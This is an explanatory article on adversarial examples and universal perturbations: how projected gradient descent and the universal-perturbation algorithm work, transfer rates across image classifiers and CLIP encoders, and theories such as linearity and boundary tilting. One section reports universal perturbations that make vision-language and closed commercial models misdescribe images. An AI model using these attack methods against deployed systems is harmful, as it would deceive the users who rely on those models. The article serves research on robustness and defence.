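# Adversarial examples and universal perturbations as evidence about what neural networks learn

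## Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and the question they raise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it, though a person would not. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is usually a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures to name what a picture contains. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a network labelled the original photographs correctly but labelled every altered copy "ostrich", although the copies look the same as the originals to a person.

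Earlier work on adversarial examples computed a separate change for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that alters a model's label for most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found the first ones for deep networks in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016).

Both phenomena matter for security, and they are also evidence about what networks learn. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may adjust each image slightly. The function this network has learned usually agrees with human judgement on ordinary photographs but disagrees with it on some nearly identical images. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether it is inevitable.

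### How the phenomenon came to light

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to work on spam filters in 2004, when a few well-chosen changes to an email could trick a linear classifier and leave the message readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), gave a general method that alters the input step by step in whatever direction most lowers the classifier's "malicious" score, while keeping it within a maximum distance of the original. They used it on handwritten digits and on PDF files carrying malware, against support vector machines (an older family of classifiers) and small neural networks.

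Szegedy and colleagues added evidence of how widespread the problem was in networks that recognise images. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks still classified about half of the digits correctly when random noise had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large caused them to misclassify every digit, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

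### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Pictures from ImageNet, a larger benchmark with a thousand classes, commonly enter a network as 150,528 numbers. Each list is a point $x$ in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier $f$ maps the point to one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score:

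$$k(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x).$$

The labels carve the space into regions. Between classes $i$ and $j$ runs the decision boundary, the set of inputs where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$ and the model is equally inclined to both. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, define the minimal perturbation of an input as the shortest step that changes its label:

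$$r(x) = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x+r) \neq k(x).$$

The length of $r(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the boundary. Its direction is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary at the point where the step arrives. If the step met a smooth boundary at a slant, some neighbouring point of the boundary would be closer to $x$, and the step would not be the shortest. With two classes and a linear classifier, the boundary is flat, so the normals for all inputs are parallel. A deep network's boundary can bend, so its normals can differ from image to image.

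The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation budget is an upper limit on one of these norms. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, fixed L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

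The two norms allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget, but the change has an L2 size of 1.74, far over the L2 budget of 0.5. A change within the L2 budget can move one colour value through half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

Neither norm measures what a person sees. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, and the definition of an adversarial example depends on that choice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions in use. The first requires only that the model's label change, the second that the new label be wrong for the altered input, and the third that the new label differ from the true label of the original. The three nearly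 coincide when the model is accurate and the budget preserves the true class. They differ in some of the theorems, where a classifier that never errs has no adversarial examples under the second definition but may have many under the other two.

### Finding adversarial examples and training against them

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It relies on the loss, the number that training makes small and that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

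1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small fixed amount in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has gone past the budget back to its limit (the "projection"), and return to the second step.

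In symbols, for an image $x$ with correct label $y$, weights $\theta$, step size $\alpha$ and a set $S$ of allowed perturbations,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss; it descends the negative of the loss. Taking one large step from the original image gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

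Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the expected loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimises the expected worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer replaces each training image with the worst version that projected gradient descent can find, then updates the weights as usual. A classical theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily.

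Robust accuracy, the metric for this objective, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run attacks and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable but a failed attack may just have been too weak.

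A network's measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that random testing cannot replace a strong attack, because a system that fails once in a billion random trials has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million of them. They also warn of defences that scramble the gradient, so that the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist.

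Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given image. This bound is often very loose. Both it and the upper bound from attacks describe an average over images, so *RobustBench* and similar benchmarks don't show which images are easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tries to identify them.

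### One change for each input, or one change for most

Two claims about networks sound alike. The weaker is that for every input there is a small harmful change. The stronger is that there is one small change that harms most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state the stronger one as two conditions on a perturbation $v$:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_x\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

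The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was right. Here $\xi$ is the budget for the perturbation's size, and $\delta$ is the largest share of inputs whose predicted label may stay the same. If a universal perturbation exists, then most inputs have a small perturbation that changes their label, but most inputs could each have one without any single perturbation working for most of them.

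A two-dimensional example shows why. A classifier labels everything inside a circle of radius 1 "cat" and everything outside it "dog", and the inputs are spread evenly around a ring of radius 0.95, just inside the boundary. Every input can cross the boundary with a step of 0.06 straight outwards, so the weaker claim holds for all of them. But the outward direction is different for each input. Shifting them all 0.06 to the right moves only those near the right-hand edge across the boundary, about 19% of the total. A single shift that moves half of them across needs a length of about 0.31, roughly six times what each input needs alone. With a sphere in place of the circle, the 0.06 shift moves only about 9% across, and the share keeps shrinking as the number of dimensions grows.

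If the boundary were a straight line with all the inputs on one side at a distance of 0.05, a single step of 0.06 across it would change every label. Input-specific perturbations require only that the boundary pass close to each input, but a universal perturbation also requires the boundaries near different inputs to have something in common, such as their orientation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reason that if the orientations near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that does the same damage. Universal perturbations are therefore evidence of how these boundaries are related, and an account of adversarial examples may not explain them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, observe that the common explanations of input-specific perturbations do not extend easily to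 universal ones.

The straight-line boundary also shows how a universal vector differs from a universal direction. If half the inputs lie on each side of the line, a step to the right can move the left half across but pushes the right half further from the line, so a fixed vector can change at most half the labels. A universal direction allows the step to be added or subtracted for each input, so it can change all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe this for linear classifiers with two balanced classes, and prove some of their results for directions and others for vectors. A universal perturbation in the strict sense is a vector, so a theorem about directions does not show that a single perturbation can change as many labels.

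A perturbation transfers when it is computed on one model and also works on another. This differs from universality, which means that one perturbation works on many inputs to the same model. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training digits. Perturbations computed for the first network raised the second network's error to only 5.9%, but enlarging them by more than half raised it to 43%. Random noise of that larger size gave an error of 2.7%. So the weak spots are not wholly an accident of one training run or one sample of data. These perturbations were input-specific, and a perturbation can transfer without being universal. It can also be universal for one network and have little effect on another, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that theirs transferred to other networks to some extent and called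 them "doubly universal".

### Where the cause could lie

Adversarial examples have four obvious possible causes. The first is the data, which may contain non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. The second is the architecture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the primary cause is the linear nature of neural networks. The third is the training procedure, since ordinary training rewards correct labels on the images in the data set but not on nearby points. The fourth is the geometry of high-dimensional space, where concentration of measure often puts nearly every point close to any set of non-negligible probability, including the set of inputs a model misclassifies.

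More than one of these explanations may be true, and they are hard to separate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to a range of sizes and found adversarial examples easier to construct at higher resolutions, which seems to support the geometric explanation. But they also found that real image classes occupy much smaller regions than the geometric theorems usually assume, and they left open how much data and architecture contribute.

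Researchers disagree about whether adversarial vulnerability can be fixed. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possibilities: no robust classifier exists; one exists but finding it takes too much data; the data suffice but the computation is intractable; or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. The first would be an inherent limit on any classifier. Under the second and third, a robust classifier could exist but would be impractical to learn. Only under the fourth is the vulnerability simply a product of present training methods. Mądry and colleagues were hopeful, writing that robust networks "may be within current reach", though they called their own CIFAR-10 results far from satisfactory.

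Bubeck and colleagues raise human vision as an objection to the first possibility. People seem to classify images robustly, so at least one robust classifier appears to exist. The geometric theorems do not refute this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them only as a warning, because real images do not spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) calls the question in its title ill-posed, because every classification problem has some limit on robustness, and that limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the norm. A claim that the vulnerability is inherent therefore means little unless it specifies how large a perturbation is allowed.

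The answer may also differ between adversarial examples and universal perturbations. In the drawing of the ring, every input has an adversarial example within 0.06, but no universal perturbation of that size exists. A proof that adversarial examples must exist therefore does not prove that universal perturbations must, and a training method could remove universal perturbations while leaving many adversarial examples.

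## One perturbation that fools a network on most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations for all six networks they tried, which were among the leading image classifiers of the time, although nothing in the definition guarantees that a real network has one. They used two alternative limits on the perturbation's size, an L-infinity norm of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values and an L2 norm of 2,000. The average ImageNet picture has an L-infinity norm of about 250 and an L2 norm of about 50,000, so either limit allows a change about 4% as large as the picture. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, an L2 norm of 2,000 changes each value by about 5 steps, which is hard to see.

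### How the algorithm works

The algorithm builds the perturbation $v$ out of many small corrections, taking one image at a time:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set $X$ of sample images.
2. Add $v$ to the next image $x_i$. If the label has already changed, go on to the following image.
3. If it has not, find the shortest extra step that changes it, which is the minimal perturbation $r(x_i + v)$ of the altered image.
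4. Add this step to $v$. If the sum exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest vector within the budget.
5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on $X$. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through the images again.

Under the L2 budget the projection shrinks the whole vector, and under the L-infinity budget it caps the magnitude of each value at 10. Nobody can solve the third step exactly for a deep network, so the researchers used a fast approximation called DeepFool.

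The procedure could easily have failed, because a correction that changes one image's label can restore an earlier image's original label, and the projection discards part of the correction. If thousands of images had needed unrelated corrections, the loop might never have reached its target. The algorithm doesn't search for the smallest universal perturbation, so smaller ones may exist.

### Fooling rates on new images and other networks

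Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. The table gives the fooling rates on those 50,000 images at the L-infinity budget. Rows show the network they used to compute the perturbation, and columns show the network they tested it on.

| Computed on | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
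|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 45.5% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 84.0% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| VGG-16 | 56.5% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 53.6% | 58.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 47.7% | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 48.4% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

When tested on the network it was computed for, each perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the new images. The L2 budget gave similar results, from 82.0% to 90.3%. These rates were at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the images used to compute the perturbations, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images still changed the labels of more than 30% of the new images, although at least half of the thousand classes had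 no image in the sample.

Transfer was strongest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth. It was also asymmetric. The VGG-19 perturbation changed 53.6% of GoogLeNet's labels, but the GoogLeNet perturbation changed only 39.8% of VGG-19's. The lowest rate in the table, 39.2%, is probably well above what random noise of this size would produce, though the researchers measured noise only on CaffeNet and only under the L2 budget.

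A network has many universal perturbations. When the researchers shuffled the order of the images, the algorithm produced a different perturbation for GoogLeNet each time. The normalized inner product of two such perturbations (the cosine of the angle between them) never exceeded 0.1, so they were at least 84 degrees apart. They could still be related, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a normalized inner product of about 0.003, and a pair at 0.1 would be far more similar than you would expect by chance. The five perturbations shown in the paper look alike.

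### What the comparison with random noise implies

At an L2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation for CaffeNet changed the labels of 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length changed the labels of 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried an adversarial perturbation computed for a single image, the sum of such perturbations over many images, and the average ImageNet picture, all of which changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation at a similar size.

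Random noise does little because most of it is wasted. Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is roughly flat and lies at a distance $\|r\|_2$. Only the part of a step that points along the boundary normal brings the image closer to the boundary. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a component of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any given normal, so a random step must have a length of about

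$$\sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_2$$

to reach the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is about 390, the boundary itself is only about 50 away. A random vector of length 2,000 moves an image about 5 along the normal, a tenth of what it needs, and so it changes the label only of images that lie unusually close to a boundary.

The universal perturbation has a length of 2,000, while a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to do the same. If the orientations of the boundaries near different images were unrelated to one another and to the boundaries' distances from the images, the universal perturbation would also need a length of about 20,000 on images not used to compute it. Since it is much shorter, it must have an unusually large component along the boundary normals near most images, including those not used to compute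 it. This is possible only if those normals have something in common.

The argument depends on testing the perturbation on new images. Even if the normals were unrelated, an attacker could add up the corrections for the images in the sample. The sum of $n$ perpendicular steps of length 50 has length $50\sqrt{n}$, which reaches 2,000 when $n$ is 1,600. Such a vector would change the labels of all 1,600 sample images but hardly any others. A high fooling rate on a sample of 500 images would therefore not show that the normals are related, but a rate of 30% on 50,000 new images does.

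The comparison shows that the boundary normals have more in common than chance would give them, but they may still be far from parallel. To move an image 50 along its normal, a vector of length 2,000 needs only 2.5% of its length in that direction, so it can be within a degree and a half of perpendicular to the normal. The comparison also treats the boundaries as flat, and a curved boundary may be closer in some directions than the flat approximation suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then examined the normals directly and found that they concentrate in relatively few directions.

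### Dominant labels, and what a fooling rate leaves out

When the perturbation changed the labels of images, most of the new labels came from a small set of the thousand classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with a node for every class and an arrow from one class to another whenever the perturbation made the network classify most images of the first as the second. The graph had separate clusters, and most of the arrows within a cluster led to a single "dominant label". The algorithm did not target these labels. The researchers guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images.

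This guess suggests another explanation for the fooling rates. The perturbation may work because it pushes images into a few very large regions, whatever the fine orientation of the boundary near each image. The size of the regions cannot be the whole explanation, because random noise would then push images into them as well, and it changes only 10% of labels. The regions would also have to lie in a similar direction from most images, which is still a relation between boundaries, but a coarser one than shared normals. The 2017 study did not measure the regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that some classes crowd around CIFAR-10 images more than others, and that adversarial training evens this out for eight of the ten classes, but they used input-specific perturbations.

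The fooling rate also counts changes to labels that were already wrong, so it differs from the error rate. If a network classifies 70% of images correctly and a perturbation has a fooling rate of 80%, accuracy under the perturbation could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The upper end is unlikely because the perturbation would have to correct all of the network's mistakes. The fooling rate also treats a change between two similar breeds of dog the same as a change between a dog and a teapot.

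The more serious limit is that all six networks were trained on ImageNet and were convolutional, meaning they pass the same small filters over every part of a picture. Their boundaries could be related because of the photographs, the filters, the training procedure or several of these together, and we can't tell which from transfer among the six. A better test is to look for universal perturbations in networks with a different design and different training data.

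### Vision transformers

Later algorithms fool the older convolutional networks on nearly all images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, reached fooling rates between 92.9% and 98.4% on five of them, at the same L-infinity budget of 10. They also reran the 2017 algorithm and got weaker results than the original paper reported. On GoogLeNet, it reached 55.0% instead of 78.9% from 10,000 images, and 15.9% instead of more than 30% from 500. The original figures are evidently hard to reproduce exactly, but the phenomenon itself is not in doubt, since the newer method reached 88.1% on GoogLeNet from 500 images.

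A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes, layer by layer, how much each patch should draw on every other, instead of sliding filters over the whole picture as a convolutional network does. *In Transformer We Trust?* points out that early claims about the robustness of transformers often compared large ones trained on a great deal of data with smaller convolutional networks. When Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations on four transformers and tried them on the five convolutional networks, their best method changed between 23.2% and 62.4% of labels, depending on the pair. When they used the same method to compute perturbations on one convolutional network and tried them on another, it changed between 38.9% and 95.5%. The boundaries of transformers and convolutional networks therefore have something in common, but less than those of different convolutional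 networks.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *X-Transfer Attacks* that perturbations computed on a single convolutional encoder did poorly against transformers, while those computed on transformers could transfer to convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) recommends combining the two kinds of model as a defence, on the grounds that one perturbation is unlikely to fool both. But the next set of experiments showed that a perturbation computed on many models at once can fool both.

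### CLIP and the models built on it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) trains a model on pairs of images and captions from the web. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for a picture and its caption close together. To classify a picture, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "an image of a ship", and the model picks the description whose list is closest to the picture's. The model has no fixed set of classes and doesn't need to have been trained on ImageNet's labels.

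Huang and colleagues computed one perturbation on a pool of 64 CLIP encoders, with an L-infinity budget of 12/255, and tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. They measured success as the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a loss of 75%. The loss averaged 75.6% over the nine encoders and eight sets of images, and 63.4% on ImageNet. The perturbation must have changed the labels of at least that share of the correctly labelled images, which is most of them. Seven of the nine encoders were vision transformers. Even if the two convolutional encoders had lost all their accuracy, the transformers would have lost 69% of theirs on average.

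So universal perturbations require neither convolutional filters nor training on ImageNet's thousand labels. They also depend little on the sample images. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 16 encoders, Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet photographs with pictures from another collection, and the average loss fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The choice of encoders mattered much more. A perturbation from a single encoder caused a loss of 48.4%, and an earlier method called AdvCLIP, designed for attackers who know the encoder behind their target, caused about 3%. The strongest older method designed for ordinary image classifiers used three convolutional ImageNet networks and no CLIP encoder, but it caused a loss of 50.8%, almost as much as the 51.6% of the best older method designed for CLIP.

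Dominant labels appear here too, and the share of images they take varies, which bears on the guess about large regions. Huang and colleagues added their perturbation to several sets of images and recorded the labels that one CLIP encoder chose. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes, 99.2% of the images became "ray". On CIFAR-10, 87.6% became "ship", and on a set of traffic signs, 76.0% became a warning of snow or ice. On ImageNet, the most common label was "jay", with 18.0%, and the next had 3.4%. The encoder was the same every time, but the images and the list of possible labels differed, so how far one label dominates is not a fixed property of the network. It may depend largely on which description on the list lies nearest to where the perturbed images end up.

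Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, process images with a CLIP encoder and pass its output to a language model. Huang and colleagues tried the same perturbation on four of them, again without access to their encoders. The drop in score ranged from 4.0% for MiniGPT-4 to 67.3% for BLIP2, both on questions from blind users. With the perturbation added, LLaVA described a photograph of a river among mountains as a book cover. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have the same original encoder, but on one captioning test OpenFlamingo lost 53.3% of its score and LLaVA lost 29.6%, so the damage also depends on what follows the encoder.

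Commercial models are harder to study because outsiders cannot inspect them. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sought a single perturbation that would make a model describe any picture as if it showed a target chosen by the attacker, a more demanding goal than changing a label. They computed the perturbations on public encoders, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on new images. Their success rate exceeded that of the strongest universal method they compared it with by 23.7 percentage points on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Google's Gemini-2.0. Both models date from 2024, and the budget is larger than in the 2017 study, so the results are weak evidence of how vulnerable the newest commercial models are to smaller changes.

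Universal perturbations still fail to transfer to some models. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) reports that ordinary universal perturbations work poorly against models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from several views. Training also affects transfer. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned with adversarial training at a budget of 2/255. Ordinary encoders lost 75.6% of their accuracy under a perturbation that made these two lose only 13.4% and 6.6%. When Huang and colleagues instead kept the perturbation small in the L2 norm, the losses rose to 58.3% and 27.0%. They had computed both perturbations on other encoders, and one computed on the fine-tuned encoders themselves might reduce accuracy more.

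## The argument that networks are too linear, and its tests

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In their view, the space of images might be full of tiny pockets where a network misclassifies images, too small to turn up in a test set but so numerous that one lies close to every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions, and that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

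### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each of the $n$ input values by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the total. Suppose an attacker wants to lower this score and may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The best plan is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, which gives the change $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every input value then pulls the score down, and the total shift is

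$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and a typical shift would be only about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$.

A CIFAR-10 picture has $n = 3{,}072$ input values. With weights of size 0.02 and a budget of 8/255, the chosen signs shift the score by about 1.93, roughly 55 times the shift of 0.035 from random signs. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts the score into a probability, and a score of 1.93 gives 87% confidence. The attack lowers that to 50%, while random noise of the same size hardly changes it. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because a faint pattern that lines up with the weights can outweigh much stronger patterns that don't.

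### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear around each image and used its gradient in place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

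This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. For logistic regression, it finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the L-infinity bound.

On MNIST, the method was allowed to change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, and a linear ten-class model then had an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deep network of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of logistic regression on 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The limit on pixel changes was about eight times the 8/255 that later became standard for CIFAR-10, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read the altered digits.

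Training on random noise gave almost no protection. Maxout networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with two kinds of noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, whereas training on fast gradient sign examples cut the error to 17.9%. This is expected from the arithmetic above, since random noise rarely lines up with the gradient. They also tried a strongly non-linear model, a radial basis function network, which is confident only near certain points in the input space. It still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. They could not build deeper models of this kind, because every model non-linear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data poorly.

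These results show that the gradient points in a harmful direction, but not that the loss rises linearly along it, because a single step can also succeed on a curved function.

### What a linear model predicts about universal perturbations

A linear two-class model has the same weights for every input, so $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is a universal direction. The 99% error on 3s and 7s depends on adding the step for one digit and subtracting it for the other. A single fixed vector could change only about half the labels, as with any straight boundary between two balanced classes. The limit is higher with more classes, because a vector that favours one class can move images from all the other classes into that class.

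Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations carry over from one clean image to another because the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it is added to. But their linearity argument for deep networks concerns the neighbourhood of a single image. A network could be perfectly linear near each of two images and still have perpendicular gradients at them. Explaining universal perturbations requires the stronger claim that the whole network resembles one linear function.

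"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggested that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. When a maxout network and a linear model both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function network and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time. These results support a shared linear component in networks trained on digits, which a linear classifier can already classify well. They are much weaker evidence about networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes.

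### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Linearity and many dimensions are not enough to explain adversarial examples, because a linear classifier of large images can have none. Tanay and Griffin (2016) built such a classifier in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Their images had 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes.

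Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that the attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs, but so can the score that the attacker has to overcome. For a linear classifier with constant $b$, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues considered only the denominator. If the image has a pattern that matches the weights, the numerator also grows in proportion to $n$, and the ratio stays the same. Tanay and Griffin checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many inputs. The classifiers for the two sizes both misclassified 2.7% of clean digits, and both misclassified 99% when the change was about 0.16 per pixel.

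Their alternative starts from the fact that images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Take a boundary halfway between the average images of two classes, and let $b$ now stand for the unit vector that joins the averages. Tilt the boundary towards a perpendicular direction $z$ in which the data barely vary, so that its normal becomes

$$c = \cos\theta\; b + \sin\theta\; z.$$

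Tilting the boundary by an angle $\theta$ hardly changes the labels of real images, because the images barely vary along $z$. But the distance from each class average to the boundary shrinks in proportion to $\cos\theta$, so at large tilts a small step along $z$ is enough to cross it. In one of their calculations, the data's variance along $z$ is a millionth of its variance in the other relevant direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of the labels, while the distance falls to about a sixth of its earlier value.

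Training can produce such tilts. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. With the strongest penalty, the boundary was tilted by no more than about 4 degrees. With the weakest, it was tilted by about 83 degrees, the classifier overfitted its training digits, and the adversarial changes became faint and noise-like, much as they are for deep networks. They guessed that deep networks overfit in the same way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

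Overfitting probably does not fully explain adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected that it cannot easily explain why separately trained models make the same mistakes. In Tanay and Griffin's own results, moderate tilts lowered the error on new digits. When they rescaled the data so that every direction had equal variance, a standard preprocessing step, the best-performing classifier still classified clean digits well, but it was tilted by almost exactly 90 degrees and had adversarial examples at distances of around $10^{-18}$.

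### Do larger images make networks more vulnerable?

The figure $\epsilon m n$ suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that $m$ doesn't stay fixed. Before training, engineers set the weights at random with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the strength of the signal stays the same from layer to layer. The shift then grows as

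$$\epsilon\cdot n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\epsilon\sqrt n.$$

For CIFAR-10 this typical weight is 0.018, close to the 0.02 in the worked example. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies the number of inputs by 49 but the shift by only 7. The score itself doesn't grow under this scheme, so Tanay and Griffin's objection doesn't apply to a network before training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the shift grows with $\sqrt n$ at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, however their layers are arranged.

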